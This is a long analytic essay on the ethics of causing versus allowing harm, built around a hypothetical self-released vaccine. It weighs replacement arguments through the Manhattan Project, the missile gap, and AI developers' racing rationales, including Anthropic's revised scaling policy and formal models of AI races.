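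A defender can reply that many useful boundaries are arbitrary. No fact about driving makes 50 km/h the correct speed limit in a town. But drivers benefit from a shared limit that somebody else set in advance, so this defence doesn't apply to a threshold that a laboratory picks for itself in the middle of a pandemic.

### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that any extra weight on caused harm leads to a much stranger result. They think it implies that people should do almost nothing at all. Their argument has six premises:

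1. Ordinary actions have enormous effects that nobody can foresee. Driving to a supermarket slightly delays other people, which can change when they conceive a child and therefore which child is born. That child will go on to affect many others. Some people will die in car crashes that would not otherwise have happened, and others will escape crashes that would have killed them.
2. The person acting has no more reason to expect benefits than harms among these effects.
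3. Reasons against causing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing an equal harm, and stronger than reasons for providing an equal benefit.
4. Providing a benefit has no similar advantage over allowing one. If somebody else could save five people with the only vial of a drug, you should let them have it instead of using it to save one person yourself.
5. People who don't know what their actions will lead to should weigh each possible outcome by its probability.
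6. The unforeseeable effects are so large that they outweigh the foreseeable ones.

Suppose a trip to the supermarket will indirectly cause 100 deaths and prevent 100. If deaths caused and deaths prevented count equally, they cancel out. If each death caused counts k times as much as a death prevented, the total is 100 − 100k, which is −100 when k is 2 and negative for any k above 1. The benefit of getting groceries can't make up for that. Staying at home also affects who lives and dies, but a person who stays home seems only to allow those deaths. The same reasoning applies to nearly everything else people do.

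MacAskill and Mogensen compare going shopping to rolling an enchanted pair of dice. Anyone who rolls the dice wins a dollar, and the roll will either save a life or kill someone, with roughly equal odds. Most deontologists would refuse to roll, so by the same reasoning they should refuse to go shopping and sit still instead. MacAskill and Mogensen think this conclusion is absurd, and that deontologists must therefore give up some part of their view.

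One way out, based on James Lenman's work, is to ignore effects that nobody could foresee. But "unforeseeable" is hard to define. If it means any effect below a certain probability, then people could ignore a risk just under that cutoff whether it would kill one person or a million. This would be a disastrous rule for anyone considering a catastrophic risk.

Another possible reply is that the later deaths happen through other people's free choices. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that Hitler and Stalin killed millions through intermediaries. A third reply is that sitting still can also cause harm. If an earthquake throws you onto another person's chest and you stay there until she suffocates, you haven't merely allowed her to die. But that case is unusual. Even if the argument doesn't require people to sit still, it may require an equally unattractive way of life.

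MacAskill and Mogensen prefer to accept that people may act if they are trying to improve the very long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of an engineered pandemic. The intended benefits are then large enough to compete with the unforeseeable harms. This solution is extremely demanding because it would permit work on catastrophic risks and little else. The laboratory would also still have to consider its foreseeable 1% chance of backfire.

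Unruh (2023) offers a less drastic reply in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*. On her view, causing harm is harder to justify than allowing it only if the action raises somebody's risk of harm, judged by what people could know beforehand. Poisoning a teapot therefore needs special justification, but a trip to the supermarket doesn't, because it is as likely to protect any given person from a distant accident as to cause one. This seems the most promising reply because it keeps the constraint for the cases that made people believe in it, but it raises a difficult question about the vaccine.

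### Consent to risk

If the pandemic threatens everyone equally, the release would lower each person's risk from 5% to about 4%, so each person would have a selfish reason to want it, even though nobody had asked them. On Unruh's view, harm the laboratory causes might then get no extra weight, and the laboratory could go back to comparing r × e with b.

In practice, risks are rarely spread so evenly. People who have already recovered from the disease might face only a 0.5% risk from the pandemic, mainly from a possible breakdown of society. The vaccine would reduce this to 0.3%, but a mutated vaccine virus could still infect them. If the mutated virus added the full 1%, their total risk would rise to about 1.3%. They could reasonably complain that the laboratory had endangered them to help other people.

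Even reducing everyone's risk equally may not be enough to justify causing harm. MacAskill and Mogensen discuss an example from Frances Kamm in which a community considers buying an ambulance with a computer that prevents it from braking for a pedestrian when stopping would cost the lives of a larger number of patients. Everyone is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, so the ambulance improves everyone's chances of survival. MacAskill and Mogensen still think the community is not permitted to use it.

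Not everyone will share that reaction, and ordinary vaccination is a reason to question it. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, mention a vaccine against whooping cough and two other diseases that at the time caused a serious, permanent injury in about 1 in 310,000 doses. This was far less harm than whooping cough alone had once done to infants. If vaccination is acceptable because it makes each child safer, the same reason seems to count for something in the ambulance case. One difference is that the ambulance kills a particular person in plain view, while nobody can tell in advance which child a vaccine will injure. The laboratory's release is more like vaccination in this respect.

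A stronger version of the defence is that the people the release killed would have died anyway. Ritov and Baron tested how much this matters by asking 53 students to imagine a disease that kills 10 of every 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevents it but kills some children. The students chose the highest vaccine death rate that a government should accept in a compulsory programme. When the vaccine might kill children who would have survived the disease, only 9% accepted a death rate of 9 or more in 10,000. When it would kill only children who would otherwise have died of the disease, 47% accepted a rate of 9.

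The laboratory can't use this defence. Without a release, the pandemic has a 95% chance of not becoming a catastrophe, so if the two risks are independent, a backfire would nearly always kill people who would otherwise have lived.

The remaining complaint is that the laboratory has no authority to act on people without their consent. A patient may refuse an operation that would improve her chances of survival, and a surgeon who operates anyway has wronged her even if she recovers. Quinn's argument about people's bodies supports this, since having a say over one's body means more than having others act in one's interests. The few hundred volunteers in the laboratory's plan have agreed to take the vaccine, but they would infect millions of people who have not agreed.

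A rule that nobody may impose a risk without consent would be too strict, because it would forbid driving. People accept the risks of traffic partly because each risk is small, nearly everyone benefits, and public rules limit what drivers may do. The laboratory can offer a benefit, but the risk it imposes isn't small, and the public has had no chance to influence any rules that limit it. Lowering people's risk therefore answers the complaint that the laboratory has made them worse off, but not the complaint that it decided for them.

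### Omission bias

Psychologists have often treated the preference for allowing harm over causing it as an error. They call it omission bias, and vaccination is one of their standard examples. In a second experiment, Ritov and Baron asked students whether they would vaccinate their own child against a flu that kills 10 of every 10,000 children. On average, the 24 students whose answers they analysed would accept at most about 5.5 deaths per 10,000 from the vaccine. This implies a k of about 1.8.

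The researchers got a very different figure when they told 40 students how many children a vaccine would kill and asked how deadly the flu would have to be before they would vaccinate. If the vaccine killed 10 in 100,000, the average answer was 2,584, which implies a k of about 258. If it killed 1,000 in 100,000, the average answer was 10,693, which implies a k of about 11. A few very high answers can greatly raise such averages. In the question about maximum vaccine deaths, the answer that minimizes deaths is near the top of the scale, so careless answers can only be too low, which looks like omission bias.

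Evidence from other studies is more moderate. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) combined 49 effects from 21 samples in 13 articles. The overall difference between actions and omissions was 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). If ratings follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people who judge a harmful action rate it as worse than the average rating for an equally harmful omission. The effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions, and some tests suggested that researchers had been more likely to publish positive results. *Action-Inaction Asymmetries in Moral Scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) repeated a classic experiment on omission bias with 313 people and got the same basic result.

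It is more doubtful whether this explains why some parents refuse real vaccines. In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, Connolly and Reb challenge how earlier researchers interpreted the vaccination studies.

The choice also depends on whom it is for. Scientific American describes an online experiment in which 2,400 people imagined a flu with a 10% chance of killing and a vaccine with a 5% chance, the same ratio as in the laboratory's release. People who played a parent, a doctor or a medical director were more likely to choose the vaccine than people choosing for themselves. If this holds outside the experiment, a laboratory's staff may be more willing to accept the vaccine's risk for everyone than members of the public would be to accept it for themselves.

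### Whether the psychology undermines the distinction

Ritov and Baron think their participants were wrong. Suppose someone must either kill 5 people or let 10 die, all chosen at random from the same population. Each member of the population is twice as likely to die if the 10 are left to die, so everyone would prefer the killing. They also object that philosophers defend the distinction between causing and allowing harm by appealing to intuitions about cases, when the reliability of those intuitions is what is in dispute.

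An experiment can't show that people are biased unless the researchers already know the right answer. If causing a death is twice as hard to justify as allowing one, a parent who rejects a vaccine that is 40% less deadly than the flu is applying a moral principle, not making a mistake. Calling that choice biased assumes that causing a death is no harder to justify than allowing one.

Some of the evidence is still hard for defenders to explain away. Ritov and Baron told students that 100 of every 10,000 children were susceptible to the vaccine's side effects, that no test could identify them, and that the overall risk to a child was unchanged. The average death rate they would accept for their own child fell from about 5.5 to 4.4 in 10,000. Vaccinating was no more an act of killing than before, and no more dangerous. The students seem to have become more reluctant because they noticed that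 they lacked information, even though they couldn't obtain it.

Another challenge comes from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's experiment about a disease that threatens 600 people. 72% of participants chose a plan over a gamble when it was described as saving 200 people for certain, but only 22% did when the same plan was described as letting 400 die. Perhaps people think causing harm is worse than allowing it only because they see harms they cause as losses and harms they allow as missed gains, and dislike losses more. Kamm replies with an example in which someone is driving five healthy people to get an antidote before poisonous snakes reach the town. The driver may not run over a healthy person who is blocking the road, although all six stand to die. The distinction between causing and allowing therefore seems to matter even when everyone faces a loss.

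The psychological findings cast the most doubt on claims about the size of k. Because intuitions imply a weight of 1.8 in one format and 258 in another, the laboratory can't use them to decide whether its own weight should be above or below 2. The findings don't settle whether k should be greater than 1, which depends on arguments such as Quinn's and Woollard's.

### The reversal test

People may also oppose an action because it would change how things are, even when the change would be an improvement. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had reliable service while others had cheaper service with more power cuts. About 60% of the first group and 58% of the second preferred the service they already had, and only 6% of each group wanted the other service.

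To detect this bias in moral arguments, Bostrom and Ord propose asking people who think increasing something would be bad whether decreasing it would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they need to explain why the present amount is about right. Most possible amounts are not the best one, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were. Bostrom and Ord's example is human intelligence. Many people think a safe method of raising it would have bad consequences overall, but hardly any of them would want to lower it.

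The test works for things that vary by degree, such as how long a vaccine is reviewed, but it doesn't directly apply to the choice of whether to release the vaccine. Suppose the health ministry's reviews take six months, and officials say a three-month review would be reckless. If they also think nine months would be too slow, they should be able to say why six months is right. They may have a good answer, for example that the most important safety tests take five months. If their only answer is that reviews have always taken six months, status quo bias is a likely explanation for their view.

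For the release itself, the staff could imagine that a natural virus already gives people the same protection, with the same 1% chance of becoming dangerous, and ask whether the ministry should wipe it out. Someone who would leave the natural virus alone but opposes releasing an identical one might just be attached to the way things are. But a deontologist would give the same two answers, because leaving the natural virus alone only allows a harm, while releasing the vaccine could cause one. Bostrom and Ord set deontological constraints aside and consider only whether the consequences would be good, so their test can reveal a mistake in someone's estimate of r × e or b, but it can't show what k should be.

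## The argument that someone less careful will act instead

Someone who thinks causing harm is worse than allowing it may still feel pressure to cause some harm if another person would otherwise cause more. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams used a story about this pressure to criticize utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one with the best overall consequences. In *Against Utilitarianism*, George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will probably push the research harder.

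A utilitarian would tell George to take the job and would think the answer obvious. Williams doubted that it was correct, because it ignores the idea that people are specially responsible for what they do themselves, as opposed to what others do. He also didn't think a utilitarian could avoid the answer by pointing to indirect effects, because George's decision is too private to set a precedent and other chemists have probably already made up their minds about weapons work.

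Jonathan Glover examined the older chemist's reply in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Polish translation: Glover, 2003). He noted that people defended British arms sales to South Africa in the same way, and that the reply would also excuse hired killers and torturers, since somebody will always be willing to do that work. Most of us don't take the excuse seriously in such cases, but Glover thought it very hard to refute for anyone who judges actions mainly by their consequences. Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't help, because if every qualified scientist accepted a weapons job that an equally qualified scientist would otherwise take, about the same research would get done.

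Glover found a better reply in the side effects of taking or refusing the job. A scientist who refuses can do something useful instead, may slightly lower the standing of weapons research among colleagues, and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. A scientist who accepts, intending to work as slowly as possible, has to deceive an employer every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. But Glover admitted that these effects might not outweigh the case for accepting if the scientist has no influence, a large family to support and no other prospects.

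The remaining objection is that George shouldn't be the one who does it, whatever happens afterwards. Glover named this idea after Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel speech that a lie might come into the world and even dominate it, but not through him. Glover answered that other people suffer when someone keeps his own hands clean this way, as the victims would if George's refusal led to deadlier weapons. Glover thought we can admire a person who refuses and still believe that the refusal was wrong.

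Glover's answer is persuasive when many lives are at risk, but it depends on the older chemist's prediction being true. Williams wrote the story so that it is true, but a real group would have to find out whether its own prediction was.

### Four premises

Suppose the laboratory's staff hear that a less careful team is developing its own self-spreading vaccine. The replacement argument tells them to release theirs before the other team does. It needs four premises:

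1. If the group abstains, someone else will act.
2. The other actor will do it worse.
3. The group's action will displace the other actor's, not add to it.
4. The group's action will not make the other actor's likelier.

People easily exaggerate the chance that someone else will act. The careers organization 80,000 Hours once emphasized the idea that anyone who turns down a job will be replaced. It gave this idea less weight in *‘Replaceability’ isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (Todd, 2015), because a skilled job often stays empty when no suitable substitute is available. Making a self-spreading vaccine also takes rare skills, so the staff should be able to name the team they are worried about. Someone else is more likely to act when the action is simple, such as spreading a rabbit virus with a kitchen blender.

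A group claiming that its rival will do worse needs to compare itself and the rival on the same quality. The older chemist tells George only that his rival is keener, which affects how fast the research would go but doesn't necessarily make the rival careless. Groups also tend to know their own good intentions far better than anyone else's.

The displacement claim may be false even when the other two are true. Kuhn points out in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that many firms have no fixed number of posts and hire everyone who is good enough. If the weapons laboratory recruits this way, it will hire both George and his rival. Politicians make a similar assumption when they argue that selling arms to an oppressive regime leaves its victims no worse off than they would otherwise be. Christensen replies in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* that such sales often do leave the victims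 worse off.

The group's action may also encourage others. Glover calls such effects spirals. When fewer people buy a currency, for example, confidence in it falls, so still fewer people buy it. A release by a respected laboratory could start a spiral that draws more teams in, if it showed that the method works and that nobody stops people from using it. Even if the release displaced the team the staff had in mind, it could bring in others they had never worried about.

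### The value of displacement

In the running example, the background risk is 5%. The laboratory's vaccine would remove 40% of that risk but has a 1% chance of backfiring. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the rival team will release its own vaccine if the laboratory abstains. The rival's vaccine is equally effective but has a 4% chance of backfiring. If both teams release a vaccine, the second one adds its backfire risk but no extra protection.

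| What the laboratory does | Chance that the rival acts | Sum | Total risk, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains | 50% | 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × (3% + 4%) | 6% |
| Acts and displaces the rival | 0% | 3% + 1% | 4% |
| Acts without displacing the rival | 50% | 3% + 1% + 0.5 × 4% | 6% |
| Acts and makes the rival likelier to act | 80% | 3% + 1% + 0.8 × 4% | 7.2% |

Acting lowers the risk by 2 percentage points if it stops the rival, leaves the risk unchanged if it doesn't affect the rival's plans, and raises it by 1.2 points if it provokes the rival. So the staff could agree on the first two premises and still disagree about whether to act.

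To see how the premises fit together, let p be the chance that the rival acts if the group abstains, q the chance that the rival acts if the group acts too, and B the rival's backfire risk. When the two vaccines are equally effective, acting lowers the total risk if

(1 − p) × r × e + (p − q) × B > b.

Here (1 − p) × r × e is the protection the world would go without if the group abstained, and (p − q) × B is the backfire risk the group prevents by displacing the rival. The second term is negative if the group makes the rival more likely to act. With no rival, p and q are both zero, and the condition reduces to the original one, r × e > b.

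A group has a reason to hold back when its rival will act regardless. Suppose the other team is certain to release its vaccine whatever the laboratory does. The total risk is then 7% if the laboratory holds back and 8% if it acts, because acting adds the laboratory's own 1% backfire risk and protects nobody whom the other vaccine wouldn't protect.

So far the laboratory had a good reason to act even without a rival. The replacement argument matters more when acting would otherwise be a mistake, as in George's case. Suppose the laboratory's vaccine has a backfire risk of 2.5%. If nobody else would act, releasing it would raise the total risk from 5% to 5.5%. But if a rival is 50% likely to act, abstaining leaves a total risk of 6%, so releasing the vaccine would be better if it completely displaced the rival. The same is true whenever the rival is more than 25% likely to act.

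This result is sensitive to the rival's backfire risk and to how much the release deters the rival. If the rival's vaccine also had a backfire risk of 2.5%, abstaining would give a total risk of 5.25%, and the release would again be a mistake. If the release only halved the rival's chance of acting, it would raise the total risk by half a percentage point however likely the rival was to act, so no evidence about the rival's intentions could justify it.

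Without a rival, the release with a 1% backfire risk broke even when k, the weight on caused harm, was 2. If the laboratory completely displaces a rival, the release breaks even when k is 3, because it also prevents some of the harm that the rival might cause. This partly supports the older chemist's view, but someone who shares Williams's sense of responsibility strongly enough could still refuse.

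### The fear of a German bomb

Many of the scientists who worked on the atomic bomb in the Second World War did so because they feared that Germany would build one first. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) retells their story as a warning to people working on AI, whose companies now argue that someone less careful will act if they don't. One of the scientists, Leo Szilárd, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. In August 1939, he and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to start an American programme.

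They had grounds for their fear. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, the Allies had evidence about heavy water and also knew that experiments by Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Germany had led to the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938. Joseph Rotblat, whose disclosure set off the British project, struggled with the question all summer. In an interview kept by the National Security Archive, he recalled deciding that if Hitler could have the bomb, the only way to stop him from using it was to have one too and threaten to retaliate.

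The claim that someone else would act turned out to be false. According to Belfield, Hitler decided against a large bomb programme in June 1942 because his armaments minister and the physicists expected it to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers elsewhere. Times Higher Education's *Menacing monster with 70,000 heads* instead cites mistaken calculations and faulty experiments. On either account, the German project had practically ended before the Manhattan Project was fully under way. Bernstein and Cassidy describe the shock of captured German scientists, secretly recorded by British agents at Farm Hall, when they realized they were far behind. Their surprise suggests that a spy who relied on their own opinion of their progress might have returned more worried about a German bomb.

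Few people would dispute that a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been worse than an American one, but the scientists who started the work did not control how it was used. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, saying at dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was appalled, because thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day in the war against Germany. In July 1945, Szilárd and about 70 other scientists petitioned for the bomb to be used only if Japan had refused to surrender, and for President Truman to make the decision himself. Belfield says the secretary of state kept the petition from reaching Truman. A careful group should therefore compare its rival with whoever will end up in charge of the group's work, who may be much less careful than the group.

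The displacement premise never fit this case well. An American bomb would not have stopped Germany from building one, and Rotblat hoped only that it would deter Hitler from using his. Deterrence could still have been an excellent reason to build the bomb, but that reason depends on whether Hitler could have been deterred, not on who finished first. Sabotage comes closer to displacement. A reader commenting on the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) points out that the Allies disrupted heavy water production in Norway, and thinks they could have done more.

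The project also helped a rival it had not set out to stop. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the war, and according to both Belfield and the Bulletin article, it could not have done so that quickly without stealing American secrets. Belfield suggests that the American effort brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, though that figure is a guess about what governments would have paid for in peacetime. The espionage alone shows that a group can displace or deter one actor while equipping another.

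### The missile gap

Some of America's best analysts made a similar mistake in the late 1950s. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, worked at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force. According to secret estimates, the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles, perhaps as early as 1959 and almost certainly by 1961. With that many, it might be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground and leave the United States unable to retaliate, so Ellsberg and his colleagues supported a rapid American build-up.

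In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet missiles at four, all at one site. The United States had about 40. Nikita Khrushchev had been bluffing when he boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

The estimate of four missiles led Ellsberg to conclude that his colleagues had been wrong about Soviet aims as well as missile numbers. The Soviet Union could have built far more missiles in the years since its first test, and it had passed up its only chance to gain a decisive advantage. He thought the rival his colleagues had imagined, a power bent on conquest like Hitler's Germany, might not exist. But the estimate is better evidence of what the Soviet Union did in those years than of what it would have done with more money or better missiles.

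Belfield estimates that the build-up brought large missile forces forward by about five years, and he thinks it made the Soviet Union more hostile. In October 1961 an American official announced in a speech that the United States knew it was ahead, and nine days later the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb in history. Belfield treats the test as a response, but nobody can design and build such a bomb in nine days, so the speech could at most have affected the timing. His broader suggestion, that the humiliation contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later, is plausible but hard to test.

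The analysts' working conditions made the error harder to notice. Ellsberg worked 70-hour weeks in his first summer at RAND, and neither he nor another young colleague joined its generous pension plan, because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect. They believed they understood the danger better than Congress or the president did. The Army and Navy disagreed with the high missile estimates, but according to Belfield their dissent was pushed aside, and officials classified the corrected estimate above top secret. A group that works in secret among people who share its fears will find the first premise very easy to believe.

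### Reasonable fears that turn out to be wrong

It would be unfair to judge any of these people by what historians now know. The Bulletin article says American scientists were "surely right" to press for the bomb in 1942, given how little they knew about the German programme. Belfield agrees that their decision was arguably right at the time. The consequences of a German bomb would have been so terrible that, if one was even moderately likely, waiting for proof could have been the greater mistake.

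The laboratory's case is a problem for Belfield's advice that people should be highly confident that a rival effort exists before they join a race. A 30% chance that the rival would act was enough to justify a release that completely displaced it. A group that insisted on near certainty would sometimes let the worse actor go first. How confident a group needs to be depends on how much worse the rival is and how much the group's own action would achieve.

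Belfield's argument about the value of information is stronger. In the example of the vaccine with a 2.5% backfire risk, the laboratory would benefit if it could quickly find out for certain whether its rival will act. Half the time it would learn that the rival won't, and could abstain at a total risk of 5%. Otherwise it would release the vaccine at a total risk of 5.5%. The average is 5.25%, compared with 5.5% for releasing the vaccine without asking. The inquiry therefore lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, provided that the laboratory finishes it before the rival acts.

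Even a justified fear needs rechecking. Rotblat doubted the German threat for some time, but he kept working because, as he says in Underwood's *Joseph Rotblat* (2009), he "could not be sure" that the Germans would not find a shortcut. When he learned in late 1944 that they had long since given up on a bomb, he asked to leave. The chief of intelligence at Los Alamos showed Rotblat's superior a thick file accusing Rotblat of spying. Rotblat refuted it, but he still had to promise to keep his real reason secret, and he agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

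Belfield describes Rotblat as the only scientist to resign over this. When Rotblat asked others why they stayed, they most often said they were curious whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let someone else decide how their work would be used. The missile build-up also did not slow when its original justification collapsed. People who join a project because of the replacement argument may therefore find other reasons to continue once the argument no longer applies.

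One physicist's departure probably made little difference to the Manhattan Project. Glover has a reply to people who excuse their part in a harm because their own contribution makes little difference. He imagines 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. A week later, troubled by their consciences, the bandits each take one bean from every bowl instead, so that no villager would notice what any one bandit took. The villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. By the same reasoning, the scientists who stayed shared responsibility for the bomb, which took many of them to build, even if no single one was essential.

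These two cases can't show how often fears of a rival are mistaken. Belfield admits that he chose them because they ended in error, and he mentions that American intelligence underestimated a rival when it expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb. Rotblat himself wrote forty years later that he could not guarantee he would act differently if a similar situation arose.

### Evidence for each premise

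To support the first premise, the laboratory needs signs that a particular team is preparing to act, not merely that it could. Belfield suggests watching for specialists who suddenly stop publishing, unusual spending and purchases of key equipment. For the rival vaccine team, the signs might include recruiting volunteers or ordering large quantities of the virus. Somebody who gains nothing from a release should make the estimate, and should hear from those who think the threat is exaggerated.

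For the second, outsiders should test both vaccines in the same way, if they can. The staff would learn little about which is safer by comparing 1% from the laboratory's own optimistic model with 4% from a critic's review of the rival. They should also ask who could take over their vaccine after its release, and whether a government or company might alter it or use it for something else.

Evidence that one release would displace another has to include an explanation of how. A vaccine that has already made most people immune might leave a rival's vaccine with almost nobody to infect, but a rival that wants to sell its product or prove that its method works may go ahead anyway. A promise from the rival to stand down would be much better evidence. But if the two teams can negotiate such a promise, the laboratory may not need to release anything. It could offer the other team its safer design,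 or both could agree to wait for the health ministry.

To assess the last premise, the staff need to know when and why the rival started, and what it would learn from their release. A team that began only after hearing about the laboratory's work may speed up if the laboratory does. But neither keeping quiet nor abstaining necessarily reassures a rival. The United States gave up its biological weapons programme in 1969, and an international treaty banned such weapons in 1972. According to Belfield, Soviet leaders assumed that the Americans would cheat, and built the largest biological weapons programme in history partly in response. A group that abstains to reassure a rival should therefore give the rival a way to check that it has.

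## AI developers who say that abstaining would leave the field to others

Several companies that build advanced AI say that the technology could cause a catastrophe, but that they should build it anyway, partly because others would do so with less care. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has defended this position at length. Unlike the physicists who feared a German bomb, Anthropic knows that it has rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects to develop artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, and the people behind several of them dismissed safety concerns. It is harder to say whether Anthropic's work makes its rivals less dangerous, and what would happen if the company held back.

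### Anthropic's reasons for building

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He thinks that refusing to build it would deprive people of such benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, but that building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic's middle way is to build carefully, succeed commercially, and get companies to compete on safety.

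In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on how developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei rejects the idea that the risk is fixed, like the odds in a roll of the dice. In the laboratory's terms, the backfire risk b depends on who acts and how.

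Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top". Other companies can copy the safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and they have to match its practices to attract the best staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this.

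This differs from the older chemist's advice to George. Amodei claims that rivals behave better because Anthropic is there. He isn't claiming that Anthropic's models displace anyone else's, since he says that the race to the top does not mean building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. The company relies more on the fear of being replaced when it explains why it won't promise to stop.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

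Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. Versions before 3.0 committed the company to safeguards that would keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. If the safeguards weren't ready, it would not go ahead with training. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment.

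Anthropic attributed the change to a "collective action problem", because the total risk depends on many developers. It wrote that one developer pausing while others carried on without strong protections "could result in a world that is less safe". The least careful companies would then set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. According to gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

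The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone, but it promises to stay in line with them when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. Uncertainty about rivals therefore releases the company from the stricter standard, whereas under the old policy it was no excuse for going ahead.

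Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses and reckless ones continue, "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for. The company gave up an existing commitment because of a forecast about how its competitors would respond to a pause that nobody had tried.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticizes the company for abandoning its promises, and reports that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, now thinks specific commitments were a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* is more sympathetic. GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, thinks a company should be honest about its constraints instead of keeping commitments that it won't follow in practice. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.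 If they do, Anthropic's attempt to avoid falling behind careless rivals will have made its rivals more careless.

### A model of racing teams

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled how competition affects the amount of safety developers give up. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its speed is its capability minus its safety level. The fastest team wins, and if it chose safety level s, its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

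The teams also differ from the well-meaning groups in the unilateralist's curse, because each would rather win than see another team win. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − m, where m is its enmity. If m is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if m is 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. Winning would then be worth about s − d to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − m) × s. The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as

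(1 − m) × s ≥ s − d, or s ≤ d/m.

The leader can maintain a safety level of d/m, or full safety if its lead is at least m. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20%. If its lead is only 0.1, the chance of disaster is 80%.

Fear of the other team has a similar effect. If both teams think a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of only 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 60%. This is a problem for the replacement argument, because a company that tells its staff how terrible a rival's victory would be raises their enmity toward rivals. The belief may be correct, but if rivals hold it about one another, they all give up more safety.

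The next table shows the average chance of disaster when enmity is 0.5 and each team's capability is random. Capabilities range from 0 to 1 in the first two columns of results and from 0 to 4 in the last, so skill matters more than risk-taking there.

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability | Everyone knows, and skill matters more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 42% | 12% |
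| 3 | 33% | 53% | 17% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 27% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 44% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer together. More surprisingly, the race also becomes more dangerous when teams know where they stand. A team that doesn't know would be giving up safety for a small increase in its chance of winning, but once teams know that the race is close, the leader has to cut safety to stay ahead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, describes the result as a race to the bottom on safety.

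By this reasoning, founding another AI company raises the risk even if its staff are as careful as everyone else. In the model, adding a third team to the first two raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 53% when capabilities are public. But the teams all have the same preferences, so the model can't be used to test Anthropic's claim to be more careful than its rivals. It also leaves out the influence teams could have on each other, since each team chooses its safety level only once and can't copy a rival's methods or slow down after seeing a rival do so.

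### When companies can respond to each other

In a newer model, companies can change speed at any time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes a game in which two companies develop AI while safety research advances at a steady but slower rate. There is no danger as long as the more advanced company stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits.

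If the danger is low, both companies race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and even companies that care only about profit go no faster than safety research allows. At levels in between, either pattern can last, because each company does what it expects its rival to do.

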